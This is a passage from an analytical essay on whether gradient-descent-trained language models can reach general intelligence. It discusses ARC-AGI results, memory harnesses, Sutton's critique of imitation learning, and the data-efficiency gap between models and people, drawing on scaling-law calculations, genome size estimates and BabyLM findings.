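Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have followed a similar course. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2. A high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles does not guarantee a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In November, according to *Results*, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

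Before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet argued that a true general AI would eventually solve it, because ordinary people can do so without instructions. The Decoder reports that he saw no reason why such a system should need special help or hand-made prompts. On this view, general intelligence requires being able to solve the benchmark's games, but solving them doesn't prove general intelligence. ARC Prize's article on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, likewise calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call Astra a general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world often has neither. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

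### Learning that lasts

A person who learns a game today will probably play it better next month, but a language model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again.

Agents now get around this by keeping files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 by testing guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's input fills up and it has to start with a fresh one. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard without any weight changes in response to the test games.

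This bears on the question Byrnes and his readers left open, whether a general AI needs to change its own weights. The files hold enough to master an unfamiliar game, but a game has a handful of rules, and Byrnes had in mind the thousands of connected ideas involved in learning a trade. Even METR's longest tasks correspond to a few days of skilled work, while an employee takes months to get to know a company.

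The size of the harness effect also suggests that memory remains a weak point. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement of its July model to retaining past reasoning and condensing long histories. A model that loses most of its score when it has to choose what to write down is not yet good at managing its own memory. GPT-6.2 scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 under the standard harness, so this skill may improve with training. However, keeping good notes is still different from learning through practice, which makes the next problem feel familiar.

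Abilities are also uneven. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra did worse than the model it replaced on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. On a test of factual knowledge, its rate of false answers fell from 92 to 51 percent, which is still high.

### What people still supplied

All of these networks started with some structure that people designed. People designed attention, which lets a transformer match any token with any earlier one. Induction heads could not form without a second layer, or a change to the keys that has the same effect. People also chose the tokenization, the fixed procedure that cuts text into pieces before training. It divides "The Dursleys" into four tokens, for example, and gradient descent cannot change this. After pretraining, developers design rewards for further training, such as rewards for correct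 proofs or working programs. Frieder's system combines so many design and training choices that the paper does not credit its success to any single component.

People who think a simple search is enough can point out that little of what designers build into a network is specific to particular abilities. Attention, for example, includes no planner and no facts about objects, places or other minds. Yet a transformer trained on game moves formed an internal representation of the board, and an agent trained with rewards in Sokoban learned to form plans. These results support the premise that gradient descent can produce components that nobody designed. They are weaker evidence that it can produce all the components general intelligence needs, because researchers test for the abilities they can define.

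A defender of built-in components can point out that each ability appeared in a system whose design suited it. Leela's network learned from a search program, and the Sokoban agent's memory had the same layout as its puzzle. The harnesses are stronger evidence for this view, because most lists of the parts of intelligence include memory, and people still build much of it by hand. However, what people have had to add has become more general over time. Storing a model's reasoning is a much smaller contribution than storing knowledge of chess, and it does not resemble the inborn systems for objects and agents that Spelke describes in infants.

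In-context learning is the biggest problem for the view that people will write the learning algorithm. Byrnes named the possibility of a knowledgeable system that can keep learning by itself as the weakest point in his case, and a model that works out an unknown game in fewer actions than most people comes close to being such a system. His argument now depends mainly on learning that takes months. A fair test would give a model with fixed weights an unfamiliar job and a large memory, and measure whether it was still improving after half a year.

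## Human data in current systems and the gap in learning efficiency

Even a model that kept improving at an unfamiliar job for half a year would have started from trillions of words that people wrote. Critics therefore argue that language models copy the products of evolved minds, so their success is poor evidence of what gradient descent can build. They also argue that the models must lack something that brains have, because people learn from far less data.

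### Predicting people and predicting the world

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton argues that language models learn from the wrong kind of data. They predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world predicts what will happen. To learn from experience, a system has to act, see the results, and have a goal that makes some results better than others. Text prediction has no goal in this sense, because the prediction doesn't affect the text that comes next.

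Patel suggested that imitation at least gives a model a good prior to build on when it later learns from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is a first guess about the truth and that a system without a goal can't find out whether its guess was right. He added that nothing surprises a trained language model, because unexpected events don't change it.

Sutton separates people from the world too sharply. People write down what happened as well as what they think, so a model that has to predict the result of a chemistry experiment will do better if it has learned some chemistry. The objection about goals applies to pretraining but not to the reinforcement learning that follows. When Patel mentioned models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as a special case, closer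 to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

His point about surprise is harder to answer. Patel replied that a model can notice a mistake partway through a problem and try another approach, but the model keeps that lesson only while it stays in the input. One possible remedy, mentioned in a comment on the forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, is Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from Sakana AI that quickly turns a document into an update to the model's weights. This could help a model store new facts, but learning a trade over several months would require many such updates to work together.

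Sutton also thinks researchers pay too much attention to what makes humans special. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top of abilities that animals share. Patel brought up Henrich's work on skills such as seal hunting, which people have to copy because nobody could work them out alone. Sutton accepted this but still considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. The evolutionary timescale supports his view, since the ape brain took far longer to evolve than the changes that separate people from apes. But what took evolution longest need not be hardest for a machine. Patel observed that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, yet lack the continual learning that every mammal has.

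### Whose knowledge counts

In his bitter lesson, Sutton warned researchers against building their own understanding of a subject into a program. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that this leaves out the knowledge in the training data. A program that plays Go can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to explore, and every result is equally reliable. Text has to be written by people first, researchers have to use what exists, and the quality depends on why people wrote it. On this view, scaling up language models has made them more dependent on human knowledge.

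In the version on ICLR's blog, Rogers compares selecting training data for particular benchmarks to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Researchers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. This works for common patterns but leaves a long tail of rare ones, and nobody knows which are missing.

Sutton has reached a similar position. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He says that training on the internet let them use enormous computing power, but that the internet's limits will eventually hold them back. He and Javed, who have founded a company together, also reject synthetic data, meaning data that a program generates. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. An expert would have to know what good echolocation data looks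 like before anyone could generate it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

Rogers objects to synthetic text for a different reason. The model that writes it learned what it knows from people, so it can produce more examples of what a summary looks like but can't supply new facts. Two experiments suggest that synthetic data can do more than this implies. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one document from a related document in the same collection, then added its output to the training text. On question answering, this produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given.

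Before training a network on text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 160 million tokens from simple grid worlds, each of which changed according to its own hidden rule. These data contained no human knowledge of the world. The network then learned language up to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch, and it did better than one that had started with ten times as many tokens of web text. Practice at inferring hidden rules had apparently given it a useful prior for language. The saving is modest, but it shows that some of what networks learn from text can also be learned from other data.

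### Going beyond the examples

Reinforcement learning has taken language models beyond what people have written. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel describes it as a way to produce new data. The model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker picks out the successes, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The best attempts can be better than anything in the original text. For example, the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof to copy when it was proved in November 2026.

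However, the process can't start unless the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose the only correct answer is 20 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. A network that guessed at random would need about 10^100 attempts to find it. A pretrained model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Text therefore supplies the partial successes that a search without foresight needs.

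AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. It beat versions of AlphaGo that had started with human games, which fits Sutton's expectation that learning from experience will eventually work better. Sutton has no objection in principle to starting with human knowledge, but thinks that in practice researchers become attached to it and fall behind. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, replies that a system that discarded what evolution and culture have learned would need an enormous amount of computation to relearn it. Nobody has yet trained a system with the breadth of today's language models without human text, so Sutton's prediction about general intelligence remains untested.

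### Two hundred million words

The second objection concerns quantity. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words in 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. For most of that range it is smaller:

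| Training data (tokens) | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

A ratio of roughly 10^5 is a better summary. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for example, trained on about 40 trillion tokens.

The gap also appears outside language. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training data, self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still fail at complicated tasks.

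Developers can spread the cost of pretraining over billions of later uses, so inefficient pretraining doesn't by itself prevent a model from being generally intelligent. Patel's more serious complaint is that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, even for skills such as formatting Word documents, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

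The gap in learning efficiency concerns the slow learning that changes a model's weights. Once trained, a model can learn much faster from its context, and may need only one example to pick up a new notation. In September, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed.

### How much data a larger network could save

Larger networks learn more from each token, so size might explain part of the gap. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts current leading models at about 5 trillion weights. To see how much extra size could help, he uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with DeepMind's Chinchilla model. It predicts a language model's loss, L:

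L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for any model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the last is that from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation optimally between N and D, α times the weight term equals β times the data term. The weight term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. If the data term is 0.100, the weight term is 0.082.

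With unlimited weights, the weight term would disappear, and the data term could rise from 0.100 to 0.182 without changing the total loss. Because the data term is B/D^0.28, a rise by a factor of 1.82 means that D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A, B and E cancel out, so the result is the same for every model with the best balance of weights and data. Constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024 give a factor of about 7, and Patel's own figure is about 10, so all three estimates are far below 100,000.

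Many models don't have that balance, because developers train small models for longer, since small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original formula implies that unlimited weights would cut the data needed for the same performance by a factor of about 55, to 270 billion tokens. That is still more than 1,000 times what a person gets.

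A deeper problem with using the calculation to compare models with people is that it estimates the data needed to reach equal loss on text prediction, and people reason well without reaching that loss. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. The calculation therefore shows that making current models larger would not let them match their own scores with a human amount of text, but not how much text a differently trained network would need to reason as well as a person.

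### What fits in 750 megabytes

A common reply to Patel is that evolution did the brain's pretraining. He answers that the genome is too small for that, though he overstates its size as 3 gigabytes. Its 3 billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes.

The correction strengthens his point. At two bytes per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. Evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model's weights in the genome, but a learning procedure takes much less space. A training program of 10,000 lines would fit in about one megabyte, leaving plenty of room for loss functions, rules that guide the brain's growth, and other priors.

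Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability such rules could encode. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, they gave each neuron in an artificial network a label. A much smaller "genomic" network then learned to calculate the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. This method compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any further training. Compression also made the networks better at learning new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

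The experiment makes it plausible that a small genome can pass on a strong prior. It doesn't show that the human genome contains enough to explain a 100,000-fold gap, because the compressed networks had far narrower abilities than a person. It also began with already-trained networks, so it leaves open how a search would find such a prior.

### The case that the gap mostly disappears

Some researchers think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people have priors and earlier experience and can rehearse mentally, while many AI models are small. A new driver, for example, has nearly two decades of experience with objects, roads and other people, whereas a network with random weights has none.

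Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people rely on prior knowledge by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game, such as by replacing recognizable objects with plain blocks or disguising the ladders. When the main cues about objects were all hidden at once, people explored almost at random and took more than 20 minutes to finish, instead of less than two. Hiding what objects were or what they were for hardly affected an artificial agent on a similar game, because it had never used those cues.

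The reverse experiment gives human-like priors to a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that started with general concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games in about as little playing time as people need. This suggests that people's speed at such games depends largely on the prior knowledge they bring, though a critic objected that the result reveals little about deep learning because the agent was not a deep network. The result also supports defenders of built-in components, because people wrote the agent's starting concepts by hand.

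Network size is especially limited in cars. The computer in current Teslas has about 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A small network may need far more training than a large one to reach the same standard, and may never reach it.

Rehearsal is another way to reduce the data a system needs. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024), a descendant of MuZero, learns a model of a game, plans inside it, and repeatedly reanalyzes old experience. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did well on fast games with frequent rewards but often failed where rewards were rare. On Private Eye, for example, it scored 100 points against a human score of about 70,000. People also beat it on Frostbite, the game that Lake and colleagues used to illustrate start-up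 software.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 20 or 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire driving data, but thinks a fair comparison would still favor the brain. If a general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, using it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do now. Byrnes infers that no such algorithm exists. One reply is that the resulting network would be too large for a car's computer. That could explain why companies don't sell such a system, but researchers could still demonstrate one in a data center.

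Byrnes also doubts that counting mental rehearsal as data would close the gap. If AlphaZero had learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, he would still count 40 million games. A person replaying an event in their mind pays less attention to the world, so rehearsal replaces new data instead of adding to it. Sleep would allow more, but even if the brain replayed experience at 20 times normal speed for eight hours every night, it would get through 160 hours' worth, only ten times what it takes in during a 16-hour day.

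### Eyes, ears and the amount of data

The gap also shrinks if we count what children see. A human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. In the 200 million seconds a child is awake up to about age 12, two eyes with overlapping views would supply about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits after ideal compression, so the child would have received 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

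Patel instead converts sensory input into tokens and estimates that a person receives only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. By that estimate, the model would have received at least 100 times as much data. The two methods give such different results because nobody knows how much of the visual stream is new. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives almost the same image every second. Gwern therefore considers the raw figure meaningless and notes that researchers can usually represent an image with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

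Blind and deaf people provide better evidence. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, yet people who are blind from birth, or both blind and deaf, are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't need the missing sense. Patel likewise argues that if the amount of sensory data explained human intelligence, blindness should reduce it drastically.

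This is strong evidence against measuring experience in bits, but weaker evidence against the importance of experience. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, and learns what other people want. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in much less language than hearing people. That argument is less convincing, since a child who grows up among fluent signers can take in a great deal of language. The evidence suggests that a modest amount of rich, interactive experience may be enough. It doesn't show whether the advantage comes from a better learning method or a better prior, because blind and deaf people inherit both.

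### Networks that train on child-sized text

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, which is closer to what a child gets. The challenge's main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

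*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results so far. The best model scored 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million, while individual people score close to 90 percent. Much of the learning therefore happens with very little text. But a GPT-2 model with 10 million words scored only 65 percent on a test of the rarer constructions that linguists discuss when they argue for innate grammar. Such models did hardly better than chance on forming questions even with 50 million words, which is about how many children need to reach roughly adult grammar by age five.

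Even these models had advantages over children. Most went through their data several times. The top-scoring model took only about 10 percent of its text from speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. But the makeup of the text seems to matter less than one might expect, since GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently. They conclude that the models' results neither refute the case for innate grammar nor show that innate grammar is necessary.

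Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They still did worse than both the Llama model and people on a broader set of language tasks. Changes to the architecture or the training objective helped most. Ordering the text from easy to hard again helped less.

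The organizers also found that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues note that induction heads normally take more than ten times as many tokens to form as a person gets by adulthood. In-context learning may therefore be something that people have early and networks acquire late. But small changes to the architecture can make induction heads form sooner, so the delay may reflect a poor prior instead of an inability to learn from less data.

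Some designs could also happen to suit English better than other languages. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track with English, Dutch and Chinese, so researchers can test whether a method that reduces the data needed for one language also does so for others.

### Very large networks with little data

BabyLM's standard models have about 30 million to 120 million weights, so they don't test what a brain-sized network could learn from the same text. Gwern proposes training a network with at least 10 trillion weights, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. Ordinary training would probably make such a network memorize all the text. Gwern would prevent this by repeatedly raising the learning rate very high and lowering it again. Each rise would push the network out of a solution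 based on memorized details, until it reached one that captured the general rule.

The idea builds on grokking, the delayed improvement on new problems described earlier. It would also explain why people forget so much, and why language models with huge memories make simple mistakes. Gwern rejects several other explanations of why humans learn so efficiently. One is that children choose what to learn about, but Gwern objects that they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

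Nobody has tried the proposal at full size, and grokking in small arithmetic networks is very different from learning English. The proposal would also be hard to refute, because the network should perform badly until late in training, so any failed run might have stopped too early. Gwern suggests a cheaper test with difficult arithmetic problems. The new method might do worse than normal training at first, but its results on those problems should improve faster with more training. If they did not, there would be little reason to pay for the larger experiment.

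### A missing component or a missing prior

The most informative test would give a network and a person similar earlier experience and then measure how much data each needs to learn something new.

| Possible finding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After broad experience of video, text and virtual worlds, a standard network learns to drive in tens of hours | Networks lacked a prior that ordinary training can supply |
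| Starting weights that fit in a genome let a standard network learn a child's grammar from 50 million words | Networks lacked an inherited prior, which an outer algorithm might find |
| A brain-sized network learns well from child-sized text under Gwern's training method | The size and training schedule were at fault |
| Large networks with similar experience still need hundreds of times more data for every new skill, even with many different starting weights | The learning process lacks a component |
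| One added mechanism, such as rehearsal in a learned world model, removes the gap for many unrelated skills | That mechanism was the missing component |

The fourth finding would be the hardest to establish, since someone could always suggest an untried prior. The fifth would be clearer, but only if researchers tested the network with and without the mechanism, keeping its earlier experience the same. Even then, people might not have to design the mechanism, because Oh and colleagues have already used a search to find a learning rule that outperforms human-designed ones on video games.

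Researchers can also study the question in people by extending Dubey and colleagues' experiment. People in the disguised game still had their knowledge of space and movement, and their expectation that objects persist. If people still learned much faster than networks in games where even this knowledge was useless, their advantage would have to come from how they learn.
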